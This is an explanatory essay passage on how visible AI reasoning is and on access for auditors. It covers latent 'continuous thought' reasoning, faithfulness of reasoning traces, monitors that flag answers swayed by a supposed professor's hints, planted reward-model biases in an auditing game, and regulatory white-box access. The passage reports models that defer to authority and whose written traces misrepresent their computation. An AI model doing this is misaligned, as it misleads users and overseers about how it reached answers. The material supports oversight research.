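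Training can also remove the level of written reasoning. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason without writing its steps. An ordinary language model turns its last hidden vector into a token and takes that token as its next input. Their method, Coconut, skips the token and feeds the vector back in directly. The table compares accuracy on school mathematics problems and on logic puzzles that require planning.

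| | Written steps | Steps as vectors | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 77.5% | 97.0% | 76.7% |

Reasoning in vectors lowered accuracy on one task but raised it on the puzzles, and it used far fewer steps on both. On tasks like the puzzles, a developer would have to give up performance to keep a readable trace.

The vectors are partly readable. One problem asked how far someone runs in a week if they do three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When the researchers applied the unembedding to the first vector, the top tokens included 180 (3 × 60) and 9 (3 × 3). A single vector can apparently hold the beginnings of two solutions, whereas a written step would usually contain one. But a reader needs the activations and a method of interpreting them to see this. GPT-6 Astra's looped layers raise a milder form of the same concern.

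A developer can therefore choose which level users see, but only from what the trained model produces. For example, no setting can display a reasoning trace if the model doesn't write one.

### What a display can't settle

Showing users a trace doesn't affect whether it matches the computation that produced the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a trace should list each link the claim depends on and say whether that link has been tested. Their example is a university that wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor but worries that the model defers to authority. The example draws on their study of hints from a supposed professor.

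| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| The trace reflects the model's computation | Tested, but the evidence doesn't support it |
| The answer depends on the trace | Assumed |
| A monitor can detect swayed answers | Tested and supported |

On this evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it shouldn't show students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. Whether students see the trace is a design choice, but the university can't simply choose to make the trace faithful.

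The same applies to the first tier. TalkTuner's bars come from probes, and Chen and colleagues had to steer the model to show that the attributes affected its answers.

People also differ in what they can do with a display. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys interfaces that let people inspect, steer or edit a model's internals, and finds that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. It also reports that explanations of AI decisions have often barely reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Explanations seem to work better when users ask for them, or when the design makes people think before accepting an answer. Showing users a lower level may therefore achieve little unless the designer also plans how they will use it.

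Disclosure also has risks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's width and its final layer, and activations can reveal the text a user typed. A dashboard also shows the model's guesses about a user to anyone who can see the screen. These risks are reasons to limit some kinds of access, but they don't all apply to every display. A bar showing estimated age reveals much less than the activation behind it, and a user who sees only their own conversation already knows what they typed.

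### Deeper access for auditors

Developers can give different people access to different levels. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine internal mechanisms, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

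The auditing game with the planted reward-model biases supports both recommendations. Explanations of activations helped investigators who had no training data, but investigators who could search the documents used to plant the biases didn't need the explanations.

The main objections concern security and trade secrets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional auditor adds to the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need a copy. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work at a secure site under a legal agreement. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft, but auditors still depend on the developer to provide the right model and tools.

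White-box access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion either. Given Mahale's results on GPT-2 small, an auditor would still have to show that a finding doesn't depend on the settings of the analysis.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 calls for developers of the most capable models to give suitable outside evaluators access to reasoning traces, where they exist, and to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. There are some exceptions for models that are no riskier than ones already assessed. An evaluator under this code could therefore read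 a trace that paying customers receive only in encrypted form.
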